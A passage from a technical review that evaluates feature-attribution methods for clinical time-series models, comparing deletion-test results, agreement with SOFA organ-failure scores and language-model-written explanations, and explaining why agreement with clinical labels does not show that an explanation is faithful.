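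The experiment used pictures, and none of the five methods is a removal score, so it did not directly test permutation importance or LOCO on patient records. But it raises a doubt about integrated gradients, which performed well in several of the clinical deletion tests. Integrated gradients scores grow with an input's distance from the reference, so an extreme laboratory value could stand out in the same way as a bright watermark, whether or not it was informative in training.

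The comparison across conditions would be easy to repeat with clinical data. A researcher could train one set of networks on real outcomes and another on outcomes altered so that a chosen laboratory value no longer carries information about them, then check whether that value's importance score changes.

### Agreement with organ-failure scores

Real patient records have no known answer to test against, so Yeo and colleagues used clinical severity as a substitute. They marked the severe readings in each patient's record using SOFA, a standard score that rates the failure of six organ systems, including the kidneys and the circulation. They then tested whether each method ranked those readings above the others.

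WinIT had the highest AUC on two of the five models but little effect in the deletion test. The AOPC figures below were calculated by replacing removed values with the nearest value in time, and all figures are averages over three tasks and two databases.

| Model | Method | AUC against SOFA | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, pretrained | WinIT | 0.611 | 0.030 |
| Discrete, pretrained | TI-SAE | 0.589 | 0.076 |
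| Discrete, pretrained | Integrated gradients | 0.549 | 0.051 |
| STraTS | WinIT | 0.621 | 0.032 |
| STraTS | TSR | 0.595 | 0.071 |
| STraTS | Integrated gradients | 0.577 | 0.067 |

On both models, WinIT's AOPC is less than half the highest in the table. WinIT also agrees only modestly with SOFA. Even on STraTS, it ranks a severe reading above a non-severe one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

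Neither result shows which method explains the models better, because agreement with SOFA does not depend on what a model does. Ranking each patient's readings by their SOFA points would give perfect agreement with the clinical labels without any model being run. The ranking would be the same for all five models, even if one relied mainly on blood pressure and another on kidney function.

A faithful attribution can also disagree with SOFA. If a model relies on the fact that a doctor ordered a lactate test, an accurate explanation may highlight a normal result and lose points for it. Near-duplicate features cause a similar problem. SOFA rates circulation using mean arterial pressure, so if the labels follow it strictly, a method that correctly reports a model's use of systolic pressure would be marked wrong.

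Agreement with SOFA also depends on the prediction task. For mortality in MIMIC-III with the discrete model, TI-SAE's AUC against SOFA was 0.756, but the average over all tasks and both databases was 0.593. Organ failure is an obvious cause of death, but it is less clear that a prediction of readmission should depend mainly on the most severe readings. Yeo and colleagues call SOFA a coarse proxy that cannot capture the full complexity of clinical reasoning.

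Meng and colleagues made a similar comparison in their ROAR study. Of the 37 features that appear in six established severity scores, including SOFA, 26 were among ArchDetect's top 50 for at least one network. Those top-50 lists covered 65 of the 164 features, so a random selection of 65 would have included about 15 of the 37. The overlap suggests that the networks use clinically relevant information, or at least that ArchDetect highlights it. It cannot show whether the other 39 features are discoveries, stand-ins for correlated features or errors.

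Readers' judgements of an explanation have the same weakness. Yeo and colleagues had a language model write an explanation for each patient from the readings or patterns that each method selected. Another language model rated the reasoning about clinical concepts higher in the TI-SAE explanation in 33 of 50 cases, and higher in the integrated gradients explanation in 15. Much of this advantage came from the names attached to TI-SAE's patterns, such as "Severe Metabolic Acidosis", and without them its explanations were no longer clearly better. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with enough clinical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any method's output, whether or not the explanation reflects how the predictive model made its prediction.
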